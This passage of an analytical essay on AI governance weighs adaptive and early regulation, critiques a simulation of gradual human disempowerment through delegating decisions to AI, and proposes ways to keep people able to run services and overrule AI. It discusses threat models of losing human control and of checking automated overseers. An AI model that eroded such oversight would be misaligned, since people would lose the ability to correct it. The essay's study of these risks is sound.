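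The term "resilience" is similarly ambiguous. De Backer complains that a society can use the word to talk about loss without saying what it will lose. A hospital with three independent AI systems could survive the failure of any two, but its patients would have no more say than before. Resilience protects human influence only if what must survive is people's ability to run the hospital, or at least to overrule its AI systems.

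### Acting before the evidence is in

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, also recommend adaptive management, but they are much less willing to wait. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small faults can cascade, as when one flawed model may be built into thousands of products. They want regulators to act early, on a large scale and on less evidence, and to keep adapting.

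Their argument for early action concerns how costs grow. Closing a border helps most before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Suppose a problem and the cost of fixing it both double every year. Fixing it now costs 1. Waiting three years to find out whether it is real costs 8 if it is and nothing if it isn't. Waiting therefore costs 8p on average, where p is the chance that the problem is real, so acting now is cheaper if p is above one eighth. If the problem and the cost instead grew each year by a fixed amount equal to their present size, waiting would cost 4p on average, and acting now would be cheaper only if p were above one quarter.

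The calculation assumes that early action works and that waiting settles the question. It also leaves out the harm a mistaken rule can do. Early steps should be easy to reverse because of that harm. If they are, Kolt and colleagues' advice fits Lindblom's quite well, and it suits reinforcing loops better than waiting for complaints does.

Adaptability has its own risks, as Kolt and colleagues' survey of AI rules shows. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easy to revise, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend but lets officials change certain provisions. None of the four frameworks in the survey specifies what information should trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. For standards of human control, this gap looks more like a weakness, because officials who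 haven't said what evidence would justify lowering a standard can lower it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

They also suggest that manual human oversight may be ineffective at the scale of AI, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. That could well be true of stock trading. But AI would then do part of the correcting as well, and people would need some way to check the overseer, such as reviewing a random sample of its decisions themselves.

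### A simulation with no way back

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* makes the strongest claim against modest safeguards. In its simulation, governments focus on visible crises, hand more decisions to AI and lose the ability to contest them. If the simulation is right, procedural safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions would delay the irreversible threshold by 10 to 15 years but not prevent it.

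The central equation is short:

next C = C × (1 − δD − α·u)

C is people's capacity to contest AI decisions, D is the share of decisions they delegate, and u is 1 in years when their capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The paper sets δ, the yearly loss from full delegation, at 8 percent, and α, the loss from disuse, at 9 percent. In a second equation, D rises as public outrage grows and as C falls, but the paper gives no exact formula.

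In the first equation, capacity (C) can never rise. It stays level if people delegate nothing and keep practicing, and otherwise it falls, so any steady amount of delegation eventually takes it below any threshold. Sahoo tested slower and faster rates of loss and took the unchanged endpoint as a sign that the result is robust. But the endpoint follows from leaving out recovery, so changing the rates can't test it.

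The rates do determine the dates. In the last two columns below, people delegate everything from the first year, and the threshold is a quarter of their original capacity. That threshold happens to reproduce the paper's three ranges.

| Scenario | δ | α | Years to threshold in the paper | Years, loss from delegation only | Years, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 percent | 2 percent | 40 to 50 | 46 | 27 |
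| Baseline | 8 percent | 9 percent | 15 to 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Fast | 15 percent | 15 percent | 8 to 12 | 9 | 4 |

So the date can fall anywhere from 4 to 46 years away, depending on numbers that have little support and that nobody has measured for this purpose. One source for the 9 percent, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about how people remember words for a few seconds, and it argues against decay.

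If training restores a share r of the missing capacity each year, the equation gains the term r(1 − C). With total delegation and only the 8 percent loss, capacity then settles at r/(r + 0.08). If r is 3 percent, that is about 27 percent, just above the threshold, and the irreversible loss never happens. The paper's main conclusion therefore depends on the equation's assumption that people can't rebuild capacity. This doesn't prove that people would be safe, because recovery could weaken as experienced teachers disappear.

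The effect of the safeguards is also uncertain. The equations don't include them, and the paper gives 25 to 35 years in its main text, 25 years plus or minus 4 in another place, and an extra 5 to 10 years in a third. A delay of 10 to 15 years is therefore near the optimistic end. As historical support, the paper reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right as described, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Either way, federal spending doesn't measure people's ability to contest AI.

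Sahoo acknowledges that the estimates are uncertain and that one country's budget is limited evidence. The paper's remedies deserve attention even though the simulation can't support them:

- Budgets for long-term prevention that only a supermajority can change.
- Some important decisions that people must deliberate on themselves, partly to stay in practice.
- Separate forums in which regions and generations keep debating their values.
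- Barriers between economic, political and cultural power, such as limits on corporate political speech.

With all four in place, the paper shows human capacity recovering, but its printed equation can't produce that result. The paper also warns, without relying on the equation, that a register of complaints can make further delegation look legitimate even when almost no complaint succeeds. A government that sets up a register should therefore publish how many complaints succeed.

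### Where the approaches meet

Someone can take small steps and still choose them for their effect on a feedback loop. An insurance regulator might pick 20 of 40 similar claims offices at random and require their staff to work one day a month without AI. Meadows' list suggests checking whether this practice strengthens a balancing loop by keeping reviewers able to catch errors. Under adaptive management, the regulator would compare how well the two groups catch planted errors, and drop the rule if there is no difference after two years. This answers part of Jenal's criticism of levers, because the regulator watches how people respond instead of assuming that the rule will work.

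Incrementalists want to be able to reverse any policy, while Sahoo wants some protections that an ordinary majority cannot undo. Popper offers a way to reconcile these positions. He thought the central question of politics was how to organize institutions so that people can remove bad rulers without violence. By that reasoning, a society could keep most of its AI rules easy to change and entrench only the means of changing them, such as fair elections, independent courts and enough trained people to run essential services.

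Legislatures often give a new safeguard an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. They could instead put the expiry date on the delegation of decisions to AI. A benefits agency, for example, might be allowed to automate its decisions for three years, then lose that permission unless tests showed that its staff could still do the work. The agency would have to pay to keep staff in practice, and some of that money would be wasted if AI never failed. But if nobody reviewed the arrangement, the decisions would go back to people while some still knew how to make them.
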